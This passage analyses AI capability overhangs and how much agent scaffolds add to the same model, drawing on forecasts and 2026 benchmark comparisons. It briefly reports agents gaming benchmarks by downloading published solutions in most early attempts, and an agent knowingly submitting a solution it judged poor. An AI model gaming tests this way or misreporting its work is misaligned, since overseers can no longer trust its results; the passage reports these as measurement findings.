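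Aschenbrenner thought that three more steps would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues. Models would need to learn a company's documents and habits as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does, and work on a problem for much longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). He equated this with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with several months. He called the difference a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that models could do far more if they could use more computing while they worked.

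Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts this among the forecasts that came true, since OpenAI released o1 within months and other developers followed. But the steps arrived at different times. In autumn 2025, just before coding agents spread widely, AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) judged that o3, a successor to o1, was at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but that agents using a computer on the open internet still mostly failed. Reasoning models also needed new training, so software built around the old model could not have released the overhang.

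At the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that the economic value of AI could jump. Models that precede the remote worker will need a lot of "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure around them. The remote worker will need much less, since a firm can treat it roughly like a new hire. He finds it plausible that the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling. In that case, firms will still be integrating earlier models when the remote worker arrives, and the rise in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous". He calls this a "sonic boom". In the online chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he writes that he expects this effect, but in the PDF of the essay he writes only that it "might" happen.

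This differs from the case of the late scaffold because the last model makes most of the integration work unnecessary, rather than someone finishing it late. That effectively removes W, the limit set by working practices, from the calculation. Economic value would jump, but the models themselves could improve quite smoothly throughout.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes the more general point that if more advanced AI takes less time to adopt, its impact rises faster than its capability. Suppose a model released today takes 24 months to come into general use, and one released a year from now takes 12. Both come into general use in the same month, and a year of progress reaches the economy at once. If the second model takes 18 months instead, it arrives six months after the first, so a year of progress reaches the economy in half the time. A true jump therefore requires the delay to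 shrink by about a month for every month that passes, which is a demanding condition.

The same report counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year once it made them a priority. By that standard, a model can count as capable before anyone has built its scaffold. If many firms then did this work in the same few months, deployed capability would jump but the report's measure wouldn't change.

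David Manheim replied to Aschenbrenner that much of the economy will be slow to adopt even very capable AI. Manheim expects waves of bankruptcies among firms that adapt too slowly, but replacing those firms takes time because their assets have to change hands, so the economic effects lag behind the capabilities. This seems right for the economy as a whole, but the argument is weaker for a single industry that already works entirely on computers, where a new firm needs few assets to start.

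### Why competing firms might fill the gap early

The usual reply to such arguments is that competing firms will fill the gaps as they appear. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in a 2021 exchange over Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Christiano argued that present AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast to deploy, but that AI with intermediate deployment speeds will come in between. If so, delays will shrink gradually, and the economic effects will speed up without all arriving in the same month.

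The calculation supports this reply. In month 6 the model could handle 2-hour tasks, but the scaffold supported only 1-hour tasks. If deployed capability is the smaller of the two, doubling the task length the scaffold supports also doubles deployed capability. If deployed capability is √(M × S), the same improvement raises it by only 41%. So the strong complementarity that makes a late jump large also makes early improvement profitable. If developers always catch up within three months, deployed capability follows the model's trend with a three-month lag, and no large gap forms.

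A large jump therefore requires an obstacle that keeps small improvements from being useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that such obstacles are common. He says a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. For example, the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. He also doubts that deployment will speed up smoothly, because much of the delay comes from regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology does not remove.

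These examples prove that thresholds exist, but Yudkowsky chose them because they are dramatic. Whether scaffolds have thresholds probably depends on the work. In the 20-step job, the agent with the poorer check succeeds 36% of the time. If a person has to spend hours finding out whether each result is right, that agent may be worth nothing. If an automatic test takes seconds, the user can run the agent three times and get at least one success nearly three-quarters of the time, provided the failures are independent. Half-good scaffolds should therefore sell early in work that is quick to check, such as much of programming, and gaps are more likely to build up where checking is slow.

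### When the model arrives last

A scaffold can also arrive before models can make full use of it, as AutoGPT did in 2023. In the calculation, S is then 16 hours from the start and M begins at 1 hour. Deployed capability follows the model, and there is no unused model ability for a new scaffold to release.

Deployed capability still rises in steps, because developers release models at intervals. With one release a year, each release brings two doublings. This keeps to the long-run trend, but users get a year of progress in a day.

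These steps can reach the average user faster than a new scaffold does. If the developer puts the new model into a product that people already use, nobody has to install anything or learn a new way of working. If half of all users have the product, an annual release raises the average overnight by one doubling, or six months of progress. The late scaffold in the earlier example brought its users four doublings, but adoption was spread over 18 months, so the average user never got far ahead of the trend. A smaller improvement can therefore produce a sharper rise if the tools are already in place.

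The step is larger if the new model crosses a threshold. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time instead of 90% raises the success rate on the 20-step job from 12% to 82%, with no change to the software. Yudkowsky gives the real example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was good enough to start replacing other methods when the first AlphaFold wasn't.

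Aschenbrenner's forecast also allows for this order. He saw Devin, an early coding agent, as a first glimpse of the remote worker, and thought a full version would probably need somewhat better base models than GPT-4, though possibly not much better. If so, developers could have most of the scaffold ready before a good enough model exists.

A late scaffold and a late model can look the same from the outside, since in both cases agents suddenly start to work. Running the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one distinguishes the two cases. It also tests how complementary models and scaffolds are. Suppose the new scaffold raises S from 1 hour to 16. If deployed capability is the smaller of M and S, the new scaffold does nothing for a model limited to 1-hour tasks but multiplies the deployed capability of a 16-hour model by 16. If deployed capability is √(M × S), the new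 scaffold multiplies it by 4 for both models.

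## How much a scaffold adds to the same model

The size of the jump from a late scaffold depends on how much the scaffold adds to the same model. Researchers can measure this by giving one model the same tasks in two scaffolds, and their results range from no difference to gains of more than 50 percentage points. Well-made scaffolds mostly score within a few points of each other, although they can differ a lot in cost. The largest gains come from replacing a scaffold that lacked something the task required.

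### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit for the post-training improvements in their 2023 survey. Researchers had tested each one on different benchmarks, and nobody can say whether ten more points on a mathematics test is a bigger gain than ten more on a quiz about facts. So they converted every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

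compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced model's score.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain from using tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

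Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. Getting a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a second model choose the best of 100 answers had a gain above 26 on one mathematics test.

Many of these methods are expensive to run. LATS, the only agent scaffold with enough data for an estimate, improved performance on a set of programming exercises by as much as increasing training compute more than 10 times would have. But it cost about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt with a few examples. Part of its advantage must have come from using far more computation on each problem, and a fair comparison would have given the plain model the same budget.

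Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers rather than running their own experiments, and many of their figures are only lower limits. Each figure measures the gain on the kind of task the method was meant for. For example, training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on a test of following instructions, but none on many other language tests. The survey couldn't establish how much several methods would add when combined.

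The main limitation of these figures as a guide to late scaffolds is their baseline. In 2023 the baseline was usually a model that had no tools and answered straight away, and almost nobody does practical work with such a model now. More recent experiments mostly compare one working scaffold with another, and their results are smaller and less consistent.

### Differences of up to a hundredfold in cost

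Gundlach and colleagues published a newer estimate in August 2026, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records cost as well as accuracy. It typically tests a model on each benchmark with both a scaffold specific to that benchmark and a general one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of the same performance about tenfold a year, so the saving from changing scaffolds equalled roughly two years of that progress. Most of the specialised scaffolds also improved accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

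On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, switching from the general scaffold to one for web research helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that some scaffolds may work best on a small budget and others on a large one.

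They claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation in these results than models do. To test this, they first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together accounted for about half the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their estimates have to fit only that benchmark, while a model's estimate has to fit every benchmark it was tested on. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at browsing will therefore look average. The method also holds cost constant, and better models usually cost more, so it probably attributes some of their contribution to price.

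Most of these comparisons also use the general scaffold as their baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They also warn that scaffolds specific to one benchmark may not do as well on others.

### Claude Code and Codex against simple loops

Putting Opus 4.5 into Claude Code raised its CORE-Bench score from 42% to 78%. In February 2026, METR published a test of the same combination on its own tasks and found no improvement.

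Many people had doubted METR's time horizons because METR uses its own simple scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have worked extensively on theirs. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a basic agent loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

To judge whether a difference was real, METR used a *bootstrap*, drawing many random samples from its results and recalculating the time horizons for each one. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly an even split. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was slightly worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

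METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it ran out of tokens, so METR raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

Codex and Claude Code are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, while METR's tasks leave the agent alone. The transcripts suggest that this is another reason for the result. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user would have told it to try again. The result therefore doesn't rule out a larger advantage in everyday use.

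Claude Code probably improved results so much on CORE-Bench because the scaffold it replaced got so little out of Opus 4.5, whereas ReAct got about as much as Claude Code did. This kind of experiment measures the difference between two scaffolds, so a large gain can mean the new one is excellent or the old one was bad.

### How much a rerun changes

An agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so the same model in the same scaffold can score several points higher or lower on a repeat run. Most studies ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they couldn't tell this random variation from an effect of the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, dealt with this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The main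 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the results from pass to fail or fail to pass, the same share as a plain rerun. Switching models changed 26%. None of the three scaffolds was consistently best.

On the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

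In one of their smaller checks, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. On the 45 hard tasks, its score was within one task of its score with the current release. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold, run with a fixed model, brought no significant gain but nearly doubled token use.

A good scaffold may help more on other tasks than on these. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more than 90% of the easier tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little there. Only three of the tasks were classed as more than four hours of work, and memory and planning should matter more on a job that lasts for days.

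*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found a similar average with two of the strongest models of mid-2026. Its tasks came from four unpublished production codebases owned by one firm and from recent programming contests. None of this material was public before the models' training ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in its own developer's scaffold and twice in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from any company.

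Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with the neutral one. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty. For Opus 4.8, the true effect of using Anthropic's scaffold instead of the neutral one could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 7.5-point gain.

The average for Opus 4.8 may also hide two real and opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse on the company code and almost 24 points better on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment. If that experiment confirms it, a firm could gain or lose a lot by changing scaffolds, depending on its tasks, even though the overall score stays the same.

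A scaffold can also make a model more reliable without raising its best performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks and gave each three attempts. The best score from the three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average score depended more on the scaffold, and for the open model Kimi K2.7 Code it was 0.055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code. The average matters to a user who runs an agent once, but someone who can run it many times and check the results automatically may care only about the best attempt.

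### The same success for more or less money

Scaffolds with nearly equal success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with a 15-minute limit per attempt. For either model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two scaffolds. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

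The agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. In Goose, an agent that got stuck usually stopped. In OpenHands, it more often submitted a plausible wrong answer or ran out of steps, and in OpenCode it tended to run out of time. The patterns were broadly similar for both models. These differences matter to users because an agent that gives up openly takes less checking than one that submits a wrong answer.

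The 40-fold figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's reported total works out to roughly 750 tokens per step, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally sends the model its instructions and the history of the task at every step, and Liu and Han found that OpenCode's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 7,000 tokens. Goose's 750 seems too low to cover all this, so its count probably leaves some tokens out. Vats and Golev also say that differences in counting likely explain part of the gap.

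Scaffold costs are easy to miscalculate. Arjmandi's first version, from August 2026, reported that the neutral scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. His software had counted some text twice, because some scaffolds include stored text in their totals and others list it separately. He corrected the error in September, and the ratios fell to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and to 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus 4.8 range is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records.

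Liu and Han calculated cost from each run's tokens at list prices. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending on GLM brought no detectable improvement. *A²E* (2026) compared nine scaffolds running GPT-5.6 Sol and found a wider range on a test of web research, where token use varied nearly tenfold although success rates were fairly close. Costs can therefore differ greatly between scaffolds, but among general-purpose coding products the difference is usually much smaller than a hundredfold.

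### Large swings with open models

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains measured from changing only the software around a model. The open model GLM 5.1, running in the general-purpose agent program OpenClaw, solved 19.3% of 350 real software problems with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one.

The minimal version required the model to write its changes as a *patch*, a text file that lists which lines to add and remove and exactly where. One wrong line number or missing line break makes a patch unusable, and 69% of the model's patches failed because of such errors. Of the usable patches, nearly two-thirds solved the problem. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the software produced the patch. The model could evidently already do most of this programming, but it often failed to format the patch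 correctly, a task that a short program does perfectly.

Zheng and colleagues then compared seven scaffolds, all with the full connection, and averaged three runs of each. With the small model Qwen 3.6-flash, success ranged from 38.5% in GenericAgent to 62.8% in Hermes Agent, a gap of 24.3 points. Much of this gap again comes from the worst scaffold. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the other five are within 10.3 points of one another with Qwen, 4.4 with GLM 5.1, and 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent's designers set out to save tokens, and someone on a tight budget might prefer it, since its full run with Qwen cost $39, compared with $104 for Hermes Agent.

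Other tests have found similar gaps. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on command-line tasks. One model, MiniMax, scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in deepagents. But each model had a different best scaffold, and the two scaffolds with the highest average scores were only 1.3 points apart. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared public entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found large gaps between scaffolds running the same model. Those entries came from different teams, so some of the gaps may reflect how much effort each team put in.

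Liu and Han traced one such gap to a small fault. On the 447 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model's long answers sometimes hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, so 34 attempts ended mid-answer, and all but one of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is just short of statistical significance. On the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent, so it isn't simply a bad scaffold.

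A scaffold can also raise a score by letting the agent cheat. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their test environments still contained the later history of the project, including the correct fix. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. Comparing a scaffold with web search to one without it on these tasks would have shown a large gain that didn't carry over to new problems.

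### Familiar tasks and familiar scaffolds

Fixing bugs from the command line is very familiar work for current models, which may be why they manage with almost any scaffold. The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds make more difference on less familiar work. *scBench-Long* (2026) tested Claude and GPT models on 21 long problems in single-cell biology, with three attempts at each, in their developers' own scaffolds and in a simple open one called Pi. Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 21 at least once in either scaffold. It solved 6 in most attempts in Claude Code, but only 3 in Pi. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Pi by the same measure. With so few problems, these results don't show a clear advantage for either kind of scaffold.

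Training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models with extra training on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. The same models without that training varied far less between scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic benefits from this effect by training Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, though their data can't confirm it. If developers do this widely, some of the benefit of a new scaffold will appear only with the next model, which has been trained to use it.

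### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking gap between scaffolds on a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

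The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models. It keeps the notes a model chooses to write down, but none of its other thinking. The second scaffold, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the history when it gets too long. The testers ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, and the gap between the two scaffolds was very different at each level.

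| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper. At maximum effort it cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard scaffold, and at every other effort level it cost roughly half as much as the standard scaffold.

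The gap was smallest at maximum effort. A model that thinks hard before each move can apparently make up for some of the reasoning it has lost, at least in part by working it out again. A late scaffold matters less when extra reasoning can substitute for it in this way. Lost reasoning might also explain the odd result in the last row, where no reasoning beat low reasoning. A model that does no hidden reasoning has none to lose, and it may put more of its thinking into the notes that the scaffold keeps.

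OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, before the company released GPT-6 Astra. In the official scaffold, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

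According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out companies' special settings to keep the comparison between models fair. That aim is reasonable, but leaving out the settings makes the standard score a poor estimate of what the model can do in practice. ARC Prize now reports scores both with and without them. The gap has persisted with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score as 70.3% without the settings and 100% with them, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon's as 49.8% and 97.5%.

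Comparing scores from different scaffolds can make progress in the models look larger than it was. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. The first score comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapter. GPT-6 scored about 63% in the standard scaffold, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the rise and the change of scaffold for the other 37. A rise of 55 points from a better model in an old scaffold is still extraordinary.

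### Which gains could cause a jump in use

Repairing a bad test doesn't change what people can do with a model. Programmers who used GLM 5.1 in an ordinary coding agent weren't asking it to write patches by hand, so they gained nothing when Zheng and colleagues fixed the connection. Most of the ARC-AGI-3 gap is also of this kind, because OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex already kept the model's reasoning and compacted its history, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way.

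Some users could still have gained, however. OpenAI advises outside developers to move from its older programming interface to the newer one, which offers both settings. Any company whose agent still discarded the model's reasoning could have improved its product within a day or two. This is an overhang in the strict sense, but a limited one, because it existed only in products that had not adopted a better method already in wide use elsewhere.

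Moving between good scaffolds is unlikely to cause a jump either. METR doubted that even a version of GPT-5 specially trained for Codex would have more than twice the time horizon in Codex. A doubling took about three and a half months at the pace of early 2026. A user who upgraded from a year-old version of Claude Code to the latest would have gained about nothing on Liu and Han's hard tasks, although the newer version may well be more pleasant to use or better at other work.

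Cheaper scaffolds could have a larger effect, at least where price limits use. Nobody would pay an agent $200 for a job worth $50, but everyone with such a job might pay $2. A hundredfold saving could move a whole kind of work from never using agents to always using them within weeks. However, the hundredfold cases compare a specialised scaffold with one particular general scaffold, and few buyers would have been paying the higher price. The threefold to fourfold difference that Liu and Han found with one model is more typical of the upper end for coding products. If prices fall tenfold a year anyway, that difference equals about six or seven months of falling prices.

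A new scaffold is most likely to cause a jump when it adds a function that every available scaffold lacks. Suppose no product had kept a model's reasoning between steps until one company added that function in the autumn of 2026. On tasks like the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's score at low effort would have risen immediately from 17.5% to 98%. That didn't happen, because OpenAI had developed the function along with its models. Experiments that compare existing scaffolds can't show whether another function of similar importance is still missing.

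The ARC Prize competition gives some idea of how much people can add to a model they didn't make. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs offline on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about each game and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The best ARC Prize listing for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, is 5.81%. The scaffold can't explain the whole difference, because the two scores come from different models and test conditions, and Frieder also gave some versions of the model extra training.

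Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, computing and training. A team that develops an agent this way will probably see its score rise in stages over several months. But Faisal reports that the competition's winning solutions are all open source. Someone who downloads a finished one gets the whole improvement in an afternoon.

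## Whether newer models need less scaffolding

Frieder's agent ran on a small open model, and scaffolds seem to add most to such models. A late scaffold will release less capability with each generation if the strongest models can do without elaborate ones, but if they gain as much from scaffolds as ever, the unused ability will grow along with the models. For programming and other work that software can score, the gap between latent and deployed capability has probably shrunk since 2023. For open-ended work and for teams of agents, the evidence is thinner, and some of it suggests the gap has grown.

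### How training absorbs a scaffold

According to McAteer, the basic agent loop began as ReAct, which was only a prompting method in October 2022. Current models go through the loop without such a prompt because their developers have trained them to. McAteer expects models to absorb more of the scaffold and engineers to delete the parts that are no longer needed.

Developers do this with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts many tasks inside the developer's own scaffold, usually several times each. A program scores every attempt, for example by running a software project's tests, and training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that start with a plan succeed more often, the model gradually learns to plan first. It learns to call tools in the right format and to check its work before it stops in the same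 way. Engineers can then delete the code that forced it to plan or check, since that code now only uses up tokens.

Some scaffolding has to stay, because a model still needs a terminal to run commands, a disk to store notes, and rules about which files it may change.

A developer can also train a model with a scaffold that users will never see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this *harness distillation* and explains why simply training the model in a rich scaffold and then running it in a plain one fails. The model keeps calling tools it no longer has until it runs out of turns. In one experiment on planning how to make chemical compounds, the success rate was 12% both before and after such training. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an agent instead reviews the model's steps and replaces the bad ones, so that the model can learn from the corrections without the special scaffold.

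Models may find some of the gains from scaffolding hard to absorb. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to do alone what another model did with a scaffold. Models of the same size never quite caught up. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The proposed explanation is that a scaffold can search through possibilities in a long series of steps, while a model that reasons only briefly can't take enough steps in sequence. The proof assumes, as most theorists do, that circuits of a fixed depth cannot solve every problem of finding a route through a network. If this explanation is right, a model can often replace a scaffold by reasoning for longer, but the user still has to pay for the computation.

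Training works mostly with scaffolds that somebody has already built. It closes the gap between a model's ordinary performance and its performance under the best known methods. It does much less to supply useful functions that nobody has thought of yet, although trial and error during training sometimes produces good working habits that no engineer wrote down.

### Strong and weak models in the same scaffolds

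If models now learn in training to do much of what scaffolds used to do, changing the scaffold should matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects published scores on software repair that fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The comparison exaggerates the change, though, because the paper lists six scaffolds for the older model and only three for the newer ones, and those three don't include the scaffold that did worst with the older model.

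Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, ran a more direct comparison in 2026. It tested models on programming problems in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one that offers little more than a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) noticed that the best models lost almost no performance in the generic scaffold. The table gives the three largest and three smallest losses, ordered by the models' scores on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

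| Model | Ability index | Developer's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across all 13 models, the ability index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

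The losses could also have a cause other than ability. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same index score, but Muse Wonder lost less than a point and Terra lost almost ten. Terra isn't weak at programming, since it did better than Opus 5.5 when run in its own scaffold. Both OpenAI models in the table lost 9.8 points, while both Anthropic models lost less than one. Perhaps OpenAI trains its models more closely to its own scaffold, which would produce much the same pattern even if stronger models were no less dependent on scaffolding.

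Naresh Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, repeated a single job many times instead of comparing many jobs. Agents had to build a small web service, and Jain used 178 automated tests to decide whether each result was acceptable. Each model did ten runs without a harness and ten with what Jain calls a behavioural harness, an extra layer of exact specifications, worked examples and tests for the agent to run while it worked.

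GPT-6 Sol produced an acceptable service every time, with or without the extra layer. The layer raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and its time from about 7 minutes to 20. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the layer and in all 10 with it. With the layer, Luna cost $0.27 a run, a third less than Sol without it.

Luna's failures were mostly small. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent that publishes as Foma, even the rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. One looked for a password under a slightly wrong name. The extra layer made Luna more reliable on details it could already handle.

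Sol's record was perfect, so this test could not show any benefit from the harness. An agent that fails one run in ten will still pass ten in a row about a third of the time, so Sol may have had a small failure rate that the harness removed. More importantly, people give stronger models harder work. On a job several times as long, Sol might do about as well as Luna did here, and the harness might be worth using again. Newer models clearly need less help with a given task, but they may still need as much help with the hardest tasks people want them to do.

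In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that detailed scaffolds now hold strong models back. Their scaffold gives the model a command line, a memory it can edit and a meter it can read as it works, and leaves everything else to the model. With leading models, it beat Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI in all 11 comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points and at about half the cost. With lower-tier models, the developers' scaffolds did better.

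A much smaller test did not find this reversal. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, ran 64 jobs with two Claude models, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 also did better in the minimal scaffold. All the failures in the detailed scaffold came from one job with a 35-second build, because that scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds. In the minimal scaffold, both models chose a longer limit and finished the job.

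An out-of-date limit like this creates an overhang in the strict sense, and an engineer can remove it by changing one number. So a late improvement to a scaffold may consist of deleting old rules. The 5-point gain in *Freehand* suggests that such rules reduce the performance of the best coding products, but not enough for deleting them to cause a large jump.

Not every comparison supports the idea that stronger models depend less on scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, publicly predicted this before testing five models in three scaffolds, but had to reject it. On the easier GAIA questions, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by 23 points between scaffolds, while the three leading models varied by only 4 to 13. But on the harder questions, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, varied by 28 points after Starace removed runs spoiled by a software fault. Scaffolds that separated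 planning from action helped Opus 4.7 most.

Two features of the experiment probably enlarged that gap. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. Turning reasoning off removes much of the planning trained into these models, so the better scaffolds may only have restored it. GPT-5.5's score varied by just 6 points on the same questions, which suggests that the effect depends more on model family than on strength.

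### The overhang debate of October 2025

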